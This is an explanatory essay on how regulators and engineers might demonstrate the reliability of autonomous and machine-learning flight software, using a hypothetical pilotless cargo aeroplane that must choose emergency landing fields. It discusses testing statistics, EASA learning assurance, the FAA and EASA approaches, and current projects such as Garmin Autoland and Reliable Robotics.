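The Airbus A350's test fleet had flown about 2,600 hours when EASA certified the first version in 2014. Without other evidence, flying that long with no catastrophic failure shows only that such failures happen less than about once in 870 hours. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

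One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and it can greatly change the observed failure rate when the record is short. Concorde carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident before one crashed near Paris in July 2000. The fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so its fatal accident rate went from zero to more than ten per million flights, far worse than that of ordinary jets.

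### The arguments of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that this arithmetic is unavoidable for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to correct each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to under 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, so the remaining faults are those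 that rarely cause failures. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Independence is also a poor assumption, because when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

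Littlewood and Strigini examined how confident a person should be in a program after a successful test. Someone who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance that it will run for a further million without failing is about one in a thousand. To give even odds on the million hours after such a short test, a person would have to have given it nearly even odds before the test.

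These arguments assume that the failure rate is constant, that the tests resemble real use and that testers recognise every failure. Relaxing those assumptions mostly makes reliability harder to demonstrate. It is more debatable to conclude that, because testing cannot show such reliability, no other evidence can. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including proofs and the developer's past successes, but thought it would only modestly increase the reliability anyone could claim. They allowed that software could be this reliable, but argued that nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

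Some later writers read the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected this reading and called it absurd to apply one limit to every system, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually have some reason to trust a program before it flies. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with test results, but it normally requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends largely on the probabilities they chose.

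Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some figure. It then uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

Suppose the cargo aeroplane's engineers are 90% confident that its software pilot causes a crash less than once in 10⁷ hours, and the authority wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what the worst case looks like. If there are no failures, it puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁷ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁵. After n hours without a crash, the confidence is:

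0.9e^(−n/10⁷) ÷ (0.9e^(−n/10⁷) + 0.1e^(−n/10⁵))

This reaches 95% at about 76,000 hours, compared with 300,000 under the 3/n rule. Zhao and colleagues found a similar saving for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the usual method requires 275 million miles without a death. That falls to 69 million if the developer is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, but rises to 476 million if the developer is only 10% sure.

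However, no amount of flying would let the cargo aeroplane's engineers claim a rate below 10⁻⁷, because their prior belief doesn't support anything lower. To claim 10⁻⁹, they would need a stronger belief, such as confidence that the software is "perfect" in Rushby's sense, meaning it has no dangerous faults. If they are 95% sure of that, there is at least a 95% chance that the software never fails dangerously.

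According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), someone with 95% prior confidence who sees n hours without a failure can expect about 10n more. The worst-case chance of completing those further hours without a failure works out at about 96%. That chance would have been at least 95% without any test, so nearly all the assurance comes from the prior confidence.

That belief needs its own evidence. For conventional flight software, engineers can check how many earlier programs built the same way turned out to have dangerous faults. For a neural network that judges fields from pictures, there is hardly any such record, and it is hard to believe it would never mistake a fenced field for a clear one. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief on a simpler safety system that can override the learned part. This approach would suit the cargo aeroplane better.

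Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest starting small. At first, an authority needs assurance only for the first few aeroplanes and the first few months, so they think 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. By the tenfold rule, that would cover 100,000 hours of service, or ten cargo aeroplanes for a little over three years. If those 100,000 hours passed without a dangerous failure, they could support a million more. This limits the harm if the prior belief is wrong, but the early flights have to resemble the later ones. They may not, because an operator would sensibly start over empty country, where the software pilot would meet few of the fences and roads that make fields near towns difficult.

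### What authorities use the hours for

Flight tests are mainly for finding errors and checking the models that engineers use elsewhere, and no authority asks for a billion hours of them. A few dozen glides could show whether the cargo aeroplane really travels ten metres forward for each metre it sinks, and how much height it loses in a turn. Engineers could then correct the simulator and use it for thousands of cases that would be too slow or dangerous to fly.

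DO-178C allows a developer to use a program's service history in place of some of the usual evidence. The developer has to show that it kept the program's versions under control, that users reliably reported problems and that the earlier use resembled the new one. The authority also considers the length of the record, the errors found and any changes made since. A software pilot that had flown with a crew to correct it would have trouble meeting the last of the developer's conditions if it were now to fly without one.

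Authorities can also extend permission gradually, as they did for twin-engine airliners. From 1953, US rules generally kept these aeroplanes within an hour's flying time of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The FAA began allowing two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, if the aeroplane and engine had a good enough record. The three-hour standard was no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 already approved for three hours, based on its design and a special test programme.

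This worked because engineers could count engine shutdowns, which happened often enough to measure and normally ended with the aeroplane landing safely on its other engine. A software pilot would need a similar measure, such as how often it chooses a field late or picks one that an experienced pilot would reject. If engineers counted only crashes, the authority would have almost no evidence on which to base each extension.

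After approval, operators and manufacturers report failures and incidents. If these reveal an unsafe condition, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or stop flying the affected aircraft. This process can work quickly, as it did with the A320 order of November 2025, but it failed with the 737 MAX. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed landed safely, but did not record in its log that the control column had been shaking or that they had cut the trim power. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots. An internal FAA analysis the next month estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aeroplanes kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March.

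A software pilot could at least report everything it did, but its logs would need to record the type of each error. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) finds that when logs show that software was wrong but not in which way, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the logs cautiously. For the cargo aeroplane, a log would have to distinguish rejecting a clear field from accepting a fenced one.

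### Counting engine failures

Hours in cruise are poor evidence about forced landings. If the engine fails once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cargo aeroplanes would have only about 30 engine failures a year. But because engine failures are rare, the probability that the software pilot makes a bad choice after one doesn't have to be as low as 10⁻⁹. As with the hidden hardware failure discussed earlier, 10⁻⁴ is low enough. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 forced landings without a bad choice would show this, and the twenty fast computers described earlier could simulate them in less than 13 hours.

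Butler and Finelli acknowledged this exception, calculating that testers could check a system receiving one input a day in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. The calculation for the cargo aeroplane also leaves out anything the software pilot could do wrong with a working engine, such as starting a forced landing for no reason. Authorities do not currently accept a probability as proof that software is free of design errors. Still, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who can measure software reliability may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

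With fast computers, the number of tests is no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the doubt had shifted to whether the simulated tests and the judgement of their results could be trusted. Suppose one real field in 1,000 has a kind of electric fence that the simulator leaves out, and the software pilot always fails to see it. If it chooses those fields as often as others, its chance of a bad choice is at least 10⁻³, ten times the limit. The simulator would not reveal this failure even if the number of landings rose from 30,000 to 30 million.

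Checking real fields would reveal the problem much sooner. A random sample of 3,000 fields would have a 95% chance of including at least one with that fence. The aeroplane would not have to land in them. On ordinary flights, the software pilot could choose a landing site every few minutes as if the engine had just stopped, and someone could inspect a sample of its choices on the ground. This would test the judgement that simulation represents least reliably, though not the glide or the landing.

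The sample would have to be varied, because 3,000 choices along one route might cover only a few dozen fields. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that treating related tests as independent can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic.

### After an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the version of the software that the claim covers. If 100 cargo aeroplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year and receive an update every three months, the fleet flies 75,000 hours on each version. Even with no crashes, those hours would show only that the crash rate is below 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

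Ignoring the old version's record seems wasteful, especially after a small change. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it a developer could count toward the new version. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million miles it needed. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no more miles. At 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million, and at 80%, about 170 million. That exceeds the original 69 million because the calculation replaces the developer's strong belief in the old version's safety with a weaker belief about the new one.

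A change of surroundings has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that had worked without failure in winter and would now drive in summer. Its assessors were 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter. In this example, 1,000 winter tests were worth about 120 summer ones. A cargo operator moving from grassland to farmland might be less confident than those assessors.

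A developer who retrained a network would struggle to justify 99% confidence that nothing important had become worse. The developer could repeat the simulated landings overnight and run the new network on stored pictures of real fields, but the new version would have no flight hours.

### Compared with a human pilot

The 3/n rule gives much more achievable figures if the aim is to match human pilots. These are the times a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes would need, at 3,000 hours each a year and with no crashes:

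| Rate per flight hour | What it resembles | Hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Fatal accidents in US private flying, roughly | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | Severe airliner accidents when British regulators set their targets for Concorde | 3 million | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | Rushby's rough estimate for recent flight software | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | The limit for one catastrophic failure condition | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

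The accident rates include accidents from every cause, but the 10⁻⁹ limit applies to only one failure condition. A fair comparison would use accidents caused by pilots flying similar cargo routes. Airline pilots today also do much better than the 1960s figure.

A software pilot would also have to be better than a human to be likely to pass such a test. If it averaged one crash per million hours, it would have only a 5% chance of flying three million hours without a crash. If it crashed a tenth as often, the chance would be 74%. An authority could allow a few crashes in a longer test, but it would have to decide in advance how many.

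A few years of service could therefore show that a software pilot crashes less often than people do, as long as its developer rarely changed it. But it would have to carry cargo over people's homes during those years, before anyone knew whether it was safer. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that authorities could set a less strict requirement for some systems at first, and openly treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. People under the cargo aeroplane's route would then be asked to accept a risk that nobody had yet measured.

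## What evidence is accepted for software that learns from data?

DO-178C relies on tracing detailed requirements, which a neural network that judges whether a field is clear does not have, and flight hours would build up too slowly to show how often the network is wrong. EASA's approach is learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in how a component learns from data and to show that it performs well enough on new inputs. So far, the authorities will consider this evidence only for less critical functions. There is no agreed guidance for levels A and B, and choosing a landing site for the cargo aeroplane is a level A function.

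EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing neural networks for aircraft, worked on assurance for such networks in two projects, the second of which ended in May 2021. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's process for neural networks, called learning assurance, adds a second V to form a W. In the first V, engineers set the network's requirements, prepare the data, and train and test the network. Once the network passes, the second V covers installing it on the aircraft's computer and testing it again.

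### From operating conditions to a trained network

The developer starts with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the network is meant to work. For the network that judges fields, these might be farmland and grassland without snow, seen from 100 to 1,200 metres up, with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of EASA's latest guidance, the agency treats this domain as a "proxy" for tracing code to requirements. A reviewer can't trace a particular answer to a requirement, but can check whether the developer had declared and tested the conditions in which the network gave it. Some conditions, such as height and the sun's position, are easy to check in flight. It is much harder to detect a crop that was missing from the training pictures.

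The next requirements cover the data, including how people label it. Suppose a field has a wire fence too thin to show up in a picture taken from 600 metres. A labeller working from the picture would wrongly mark the field as clear, and a network that missed the fence would be scored as correct. The requirements should include checking each field from the ground, at least for the test pictures.

The developer then checks that the data are complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover the whole operational design domain, and representative if conditions appear in them about as often as they would in real flights. An engineer might divide the domain into three bands of height, four seasons, six kinds of land and five kinds of light, giving 360 combinations. A set of 36,000 pictures would average 100 per combination, but if most of them came from summer test flights, many winter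 combinations would be empty. As with the 14,400 simulated engine failures, a set that fills every combination could still contain no picture of electric fence tape.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If one field in 1,000 has that kind of fence, a representative set of 36,000 pictures has about 36 examples, which may be too few to learn from. The developer can add more examples to the training pictures. But the test pictures need to keep the natural proportions, or the developer needs to correct the measured error rate for the difference. Otherwise that rate applies to a different mix of fields from the real one.

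Developers divide the pictures into three sets. They train on the first, use the second to compare candidate networks, and keep the third for the final test. All pictures of the same field have to go in the same set. If two pictures of a field, taken a second apart, are split between the training and test sets, the network can do well on the test picture simply because it was trained on the other.

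Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA wants records linking each version of a network to its training and its original data. Developers have to qualify the training software only if they claim certification credit for it. EASA prefers them to rely on evidence about the finished network, whose weights no longer change.

The developer completes the first V by testing the trained network on the third set, measuring how its answers change when a picture changes slightly, and perhaps proving some of its properties with the verifiers described earlier.

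In the second V, the developer converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer. Storing weights in fewer bits and rounding differently can change some of the network's answers. DO-178C and DO-254 still apply to the code and the chips, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that checking these items separately cannot show whether the converted network still matches the trained one. The developer has to assess that after combining them, and would be wise to compare the two versions picture by picture, because each could wrongly clear 20 test fields without any field being on both lists.

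EASA also expects some explanation of the network's answers. Pilots need to know how far to trust a recommendation, while engineers and accident investigators need technical detail, such as a map of the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. The cargo aeroplane has nobody aboard, so only the technical explanation would matter in flight, and the aeroplane would have to record the pictures and scores for anyone to use that explanation afterwards. This would partly meet IFALPA's demand for systems that investigators can scrutinise, although a map showing that a hedge affected the answer doesn't explain why the fence beside it did not.

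### A million and a half pictures

One of EASA's objectives asks developers for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a network could do on new inputs than on the ones used to assess it. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality. Let p be the network's true error rate and q the rate measured on n independent test pictures. The chance that the measurement is too optimistic by ε or more is limited by:

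P(p − q ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(20) ÷ 2ε²

To measure the error rate to within 0.001, the developer needs 3.0 ÷ 0.000002, or about 1.5 million pictures. If the network gets 0.2% of them wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%.

The number is so large because the inequality holds for any error rate, including 50%, where measurements vary most. When errors are rare, an exact calculation needs far fewer pictures. Twenty errors in 10,000 independent pictures also give a measured rate of 0.2%, with an upper limit of about 0.29% for the true rate.

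Both calculations assume that the developer chose the network before looking at the test results. If the developer instead tests 1,000 networks on the same pictures and keeps the best, that network's score may be partly due to luck. To allow for this, ln(20) is replaced with ln(20 × 1,000), which raises the Hoeffding figure to about 5 million.

The same reasoning shows why developers can't just use the training pictures. Training in effect selects one network from every possible setting of the weights. With 100 million one-byte weights, there are 256 to the power of 100 million settings, so the formula requires about 280 trillion pictures. Mathematicians have found much tighter bounds, but for large networks these are often still too loose to be useful in practice.

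EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) looked for practical ways to meet this objective. It also studied the completeness and representativeness of data and the robustness of models (EASA, 2026). MLEAP was research into methods, so it didn't test whether an authority would approve a complete system on this evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the usual evidence for the objective as a mix of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, which leaves each applicant a lot to settle with the authority.

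### Why 14 hours of video is not enough

A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 1.5 million in about 14 hours, but this doesn't make the target easy to reach, because consecutive frames show the same field from nearly the same place in the same light. If the network misses a fence in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

Suppose the camera watches each field for ten seconds, producing 300 frames, and the network is either right in all of them or wrong in all of them. The 1.5 million frames then contain only 5,000 independent results. For 5,000 results, the formula gives a margin of about 0.017 instead of 0.001, so a measured error rate of 0.2% would show only that the true rate is below 1.9%. Real frames are not quite that repetitive, so the true margin would lie between 0.001 and 0.017. But 5,000 fields along one route also share farmers, crops and fencing suppliers, which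 weakens the evidence.

Even a perfectly measured error rate per picture does not give the failure rate per flight hour, because most mistakes on the cargo aeroplane would do no harm. The software pilot uses the pictures only after an engine failure. Even then, the dangerous mistake is to judge a blocked field clear, since rejecting a clear field matters only if no other clear field is in range.

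Suppose the network mistakes a blocked field for a clear one in one of every 1,000 pictures of blocked fields. After the engine stops, the software pilot takes three pictures of each of ten fields, nine of which are blocked, and goes by the majority for each field. If the errors in the three pictures are independent, the chance of getting a particular blocked field wrong is about 3 × (10⁻³)², or 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the chance of getting at least one of the nine wrong is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the network instead makes the same mistake in all three pictures of a field, the chance of getting at least one wrong is about 9 × 10⁻³.

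The limit worked out earlier for a bad choice after an engine failure, 10⁻⁴, lies between these two results. The same network, with the same error rate per picture, could therefore meet the limit or exceed it by a factor of up to 90, depending on how strongly its errors are correlated. Comparing many fields also gives the network more chances to misjudge one, and a software pilot that heads for whichever field looks best may pick the one it misjudged.

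The error rate depends on the countryside as well as the network, because pictures that mislead the network are more common in some places than in others. The rate among small hedged fields could be several times higher than the rate measured over open prairie.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has, which is separate from how dangerous its failure would be. Its scheme began with three levels, and EASA now lists a Level 0 below them.

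| Level | What the AI does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | Cleaning up a sensor signal |
| 1 | Informs or advises | Makes every decision | Suggesting a cruising height |
| 2 | Makes some decisions and acts on them | Oversees it and can override it | Steering along a taxiway while the pilot watches |
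| 3 | Makes and carries out decisions with little or no human involvement | Steps in from a distance when alerted (3A), or takes no part (3B) | Choosing a landing site with nobody aboard |

A software pilot is at Level 3. If an operator on the ground could take over after an alert, the cargo aeroplane might count as Level 3A. But it also has to land safely when the radio link has failed, and it would then be at Level 3B. In this aeroplane, no person checks the field-classifying network's answer before the landing, although the network might look like a mere adviser when considered on its own.

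According to mefby, EASA's latest guidance proposes two kinds of oversight for Level 3: a remote person who responds to alerts, and an independent system that monitors in place of a person. The second is close to the run-time monitors that engineers already propose for complex functions.

### The European rules in late 2026

EASA has published guidance and proposals but has not yet adopted its AI rules. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance. Until the rules are adopted, EASA can apply its objectives to individual projects through special conditions.

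The first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. EASA presents them as its response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They set general standards for Levels 1 and 2. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially restricts how critical an AI system may be and doesn't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers would retrain a network on the ground and introduce the result as a controlled change.

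Bezzecchi and colleagues are more specific about the first limit. They quote EASA's AI programme manager as saying that EASA will initially accept learned components only if they include no level A or B items. The components must also come from offline supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples before the system enters service. EASA won't lower the level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

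Public comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal was expected in 2026.

Meanwhile, EASA has started to consider aircraft with no pilot. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which covers Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge). EASA (2026) says Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the human is remote or absent. EASA accepted comments until 12 August. Like the earlier issues, this one is guidance and does not give anyone permission to fly.

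Reinforcement learning is a natural way to train a software pilot to choose between fields, as opposed to recognising fences. But it disrupts the order of steps in the W, because the program creates its own data by trying things in a simulator, so there is no fixed set of labelled pictures to check. An assessor would instead have to check whether the simulator and its scoring were complete and representative, and whether the program had tried enough of the situations it might meet.

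### A standard that keeps slipping

EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the industry standard for software that learns from data, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It connects the learning process to the existing standards for systems, software and hardware. An older version of the committee's EUROCAE page gave a publication date of December 2025. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The committee's current page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026.

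The draft described in the presentation covers uncrewed aircraft, but a developer can't use it if the safety assessment requires anything stricter than level C. It also excludes reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue of the document. A study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in mid-2027.

According to the presentation, a deployed network is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation also describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at thresholds and of accepting some error. Together, these statements change what "correct" means. A conventional program that misjudged one fenced field in 1,000 would have a fault that its developer had to correct or justify. A network that did the same would be correct if its requirement allowed two in 1,000. This seems unavoidable for recognising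 things in pictures, but engineers must then decide in advance how many wrong answers the aeroplane can survive. The calculation above shows how much that number depends on whether errors occur together.

### How the American approach differs

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "top-down" and the American one "bottom-up". EASA has written general objectives and intends to fit applications to them. The FAA prefers to apply its existing rules to actual projects, settle new questions case by case in documents called issue papers, and write general guidance later.

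The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. It starts with learned AI and recommends gaining experience in lower-risk settings. Bezzecchi and colleagues list cargo operations and uncrewed aircraft among these settings. That might favour starting with the cargo aeroplane, though choosing a landing site near a town is not a low-risk first task.

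The two authorities also want somewhat different evidence. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a network and doesn't sufficiently cover the network they install. It expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the installed network and show that the network meets them. These properties include its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

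Rushby's conundrum about process and failure rates applies here too, and the FAA has the better starting point. A well-run process can still produce a neural network that is poor at recognising fences, which testing the network would reveal. But the test result means little unless someone can establish where the pictures came from, who labelled them and whether the developer had used them before. Only records of the process can show that, so an applicant would need most of what EASA asks for anyway.

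Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that such differences could force a manufacturer to certify the same network twice, which could make using one uneconomic. They have an interest in the matter because they work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. In June 2026 the agencies agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation, as Ryan reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

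### A network that suggests a cruising height

Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through part of the American process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best cruising altitude for an airliner, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The small network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence was needed without much risk.

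Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several kinds of equipment approval. The network had to meet all the usual requirements for its level.

This is a useful precedent, but it avoids most of the difficulties of the cargo aeroplane. At level D, DO-178C requires little evidence about how a program works internally, so the gap in the middle of a neural network hardly matters. Collins also had an existing algorithm to compare with, so it could presumably generate as many test cases as it liked and calculate the right answer to each. Producing 1.5 million samples would then take only computer time. To get the right answer for a field, someone has to go and check whether there is a fence. The precedent also provides only an agreed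 method, without a record of safe service.

The European trial closest to the field problem is Daedalean's visual landing guidance, which uses a camera and a neural network to help an aircraft find the runway. EASA uses it as a worked example in the 2024 concept paper, but says the paper's examples apply the guidelines only partially. A runway is also easier to find than a field, because it has standard markings and appears on a map.

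### Can this evidence reach level A?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to higher levels on two grounds. It shares IFALPA's objection to opaque systems, and it told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. No error rate, however low, would answer the second objection.

The committee writing ED-324 gives a narrower reason for stopping at level C, which is to protect against the uncertainties of a new technique. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit its own limit as methods improve, but that could take a long time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. These dates are second-hand, and they seem late given EASA's 2026 guidance on Level 3.

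Mefby reports a proposal in Issue 03 that would relax the limit a little. If an AI system clearly makes flying safer overall, EASA could reduce its required assurance level by one. A suitable level B function might then qualify at level C. But the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would not help with the landing decision. A manufacturer could also try to keep the network at level C by adding an independent level A function to catch the network's mistakes, if it can find one that doesn't depend on the same pictures.

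The arithmetic itself does not rule out a stronger claim, at least for a function the aeroplane needs so rarely. If a bad choice after an engine failure must have a probability below 10⁻⁴, and nine blocked fields are in view each time, the chance of wrongly clearing each one must be below about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. By the 3/n rule, a developer could show this by testing the software on 270,000 independently chosen blocked fields without a mistake. Checking those fields on the ground, at 20 minutes a visit, would take 90,000 hours, or about a year's work for 50 people, which an aircraft manufacturer could afford.

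Getting through 270,000 fields without a mistake is harder. If the network wrongly clears even one, the developer will want to find out why and retrain it, and those fields can then no longer serve as an independent test of the new version. The developer would have to visit another 270,000, and would still have to persuade the authority to accept a measured error rate as evidence about a design error.

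## What are the automated aircraft now seeking approval being asked to show?

Several companies have flown aeroplanes from taxi to landing with nobody touching the controls, but an authority needs much more than a successful demonstration to approve a system. Robert Rose, chief executive of the autonomous-flight company Reliable Robotics, told the US business aviation association NBAA that a prototype might fail once in 100 missions, while a certifiable system could fail only once in 100 million hours.

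### An emergency landing at the press of a button

Garmin Autoland is probably the nearest thing to a software pilot in everyday service. It lands a small aeroplane when the pilot can't. A passenger can turn it on with a button, or it turns itself on if the pilot stops responding. It compares runways, weather, terrain and fuel to choose an airport, reports its actions to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, then lands and stops the engine. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600, and later approved it for other types.

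A licensed pilot is still responsible for every ordinary flight and can switch Autoland off. This makes the system easier to justify, because an aeroplane whose only pilot has collapsed will probably crash without it. Suppose pilots collapse once in a million flight hours and Autoland then fails once in 1,000 attempts:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 realistic test landings without a failure would support that figure. The system taking control from a healthy pilot is a different hazard because it could happen on any flight, but the pilot can then switch the system off.

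Autoland made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado with two pilots and no passengers aboard. The pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland activated itself, and they let it land near Denver. It announced on the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious. The landing showed that the system can work outside a test programme, but the pilots could have taken over, and one success is weak evidence of how often it would fail.

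Autoland is for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly. For engine failures, Garmin sells a separate function called Smart Glide, which finds an airport within gliding range and steers towards it. The pilot still has to land the aircraft, and must find a field if no airport is close enough. Neither function checks whether an unfamiliar field is clear.

### A cargo aeroplane that keeps its pilot

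Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane that often carries cargo. Its first product handles taxi, take-off, cruise and landing, but a licensed pilot stays in the cockpit, programs the flight and supervises it. According to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*, a later approval would allow the pilot to work from a control centre on the ground. To get that approval, the company must add ways to avoid other aircraft and to cope with a lost radio link.

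The FAA agreed to Reliable Robotics' certification basis in 2022 and accepted its certification plan in June 2023. It then accepted the means of compliance through issue papers, as Robotics and Automation News (2024) reported. Reliable Robotics says the plan uses existing rules, with no special conditions or exemptions. The company still had to produce most of the evidence, including flight tests, simulator tests, proof that the simulator was realistic, and tests of each piece of hardware.

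Rose told NBAA around 2023, "We don't use AI on the airplane." The company can therefore use ordinary software certification and avoid the unsettled rules for neural networks. Its system also rejects any flight plan that would take the aircraft into terrain. Conventional code can do this by checking the plan against a map, but it would miss obstacles that aren't on the map, such as a new fence.

In October 2026, a Reliable Caravan taxied, took off and landed by itself at Albuquerque's main airport. A safety pilot was aboard, and a remote pilot supervised from California. The company had already flown a Caravan with nobody aboard in 2023, but neither flight earned the company a certificate for the system.

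Progress towards that certificate has been slow, even with an accepted plan for what the company has to show. In 2023, Rose expected approval to take another 18 to 24 months. In October 2026, the estimate was still 18 to 24 months, with at least three years before the pilot could move to the ground, according to *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026) on the investor site Nexithon Technologies.

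If the engine fails on the first version, the pilot in the cockpit chooses where to land. A remote pilot would have to choose using only what the cameras and radio link provided. If the link failed too, the problem would be the same as for the invented cargo aeroplane. The second approval will therefore be much harder to support than the first.

### Understanding air traffic control

Merlin, a Boston company, is developing a system to fly existing aircraft from take-off to touchdown. It has described a gradual path from assisting pilots to reducing crews and eventually flying without pilots. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority leads the certification work, with the FAA taking part so that it can consider approving the result in the United States.

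In August 2026, Merlin announced that two components had completed the verification review, the third of the four software reviews described earlier (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*). Before final approval, the software must still pass its last review, and Merlin must show that the complete system is safe in the aircraft.

One of the components is the flight control computer. The other replies to air traffic controllers and turns their instructions about heading, altitude and speed into commands for that computer. It uses machine learning to interpret their speech. Merlin and the New Zealand authority have closed an issue paper in which they agreed what evidence this needs, but Merlin still has to produce it.

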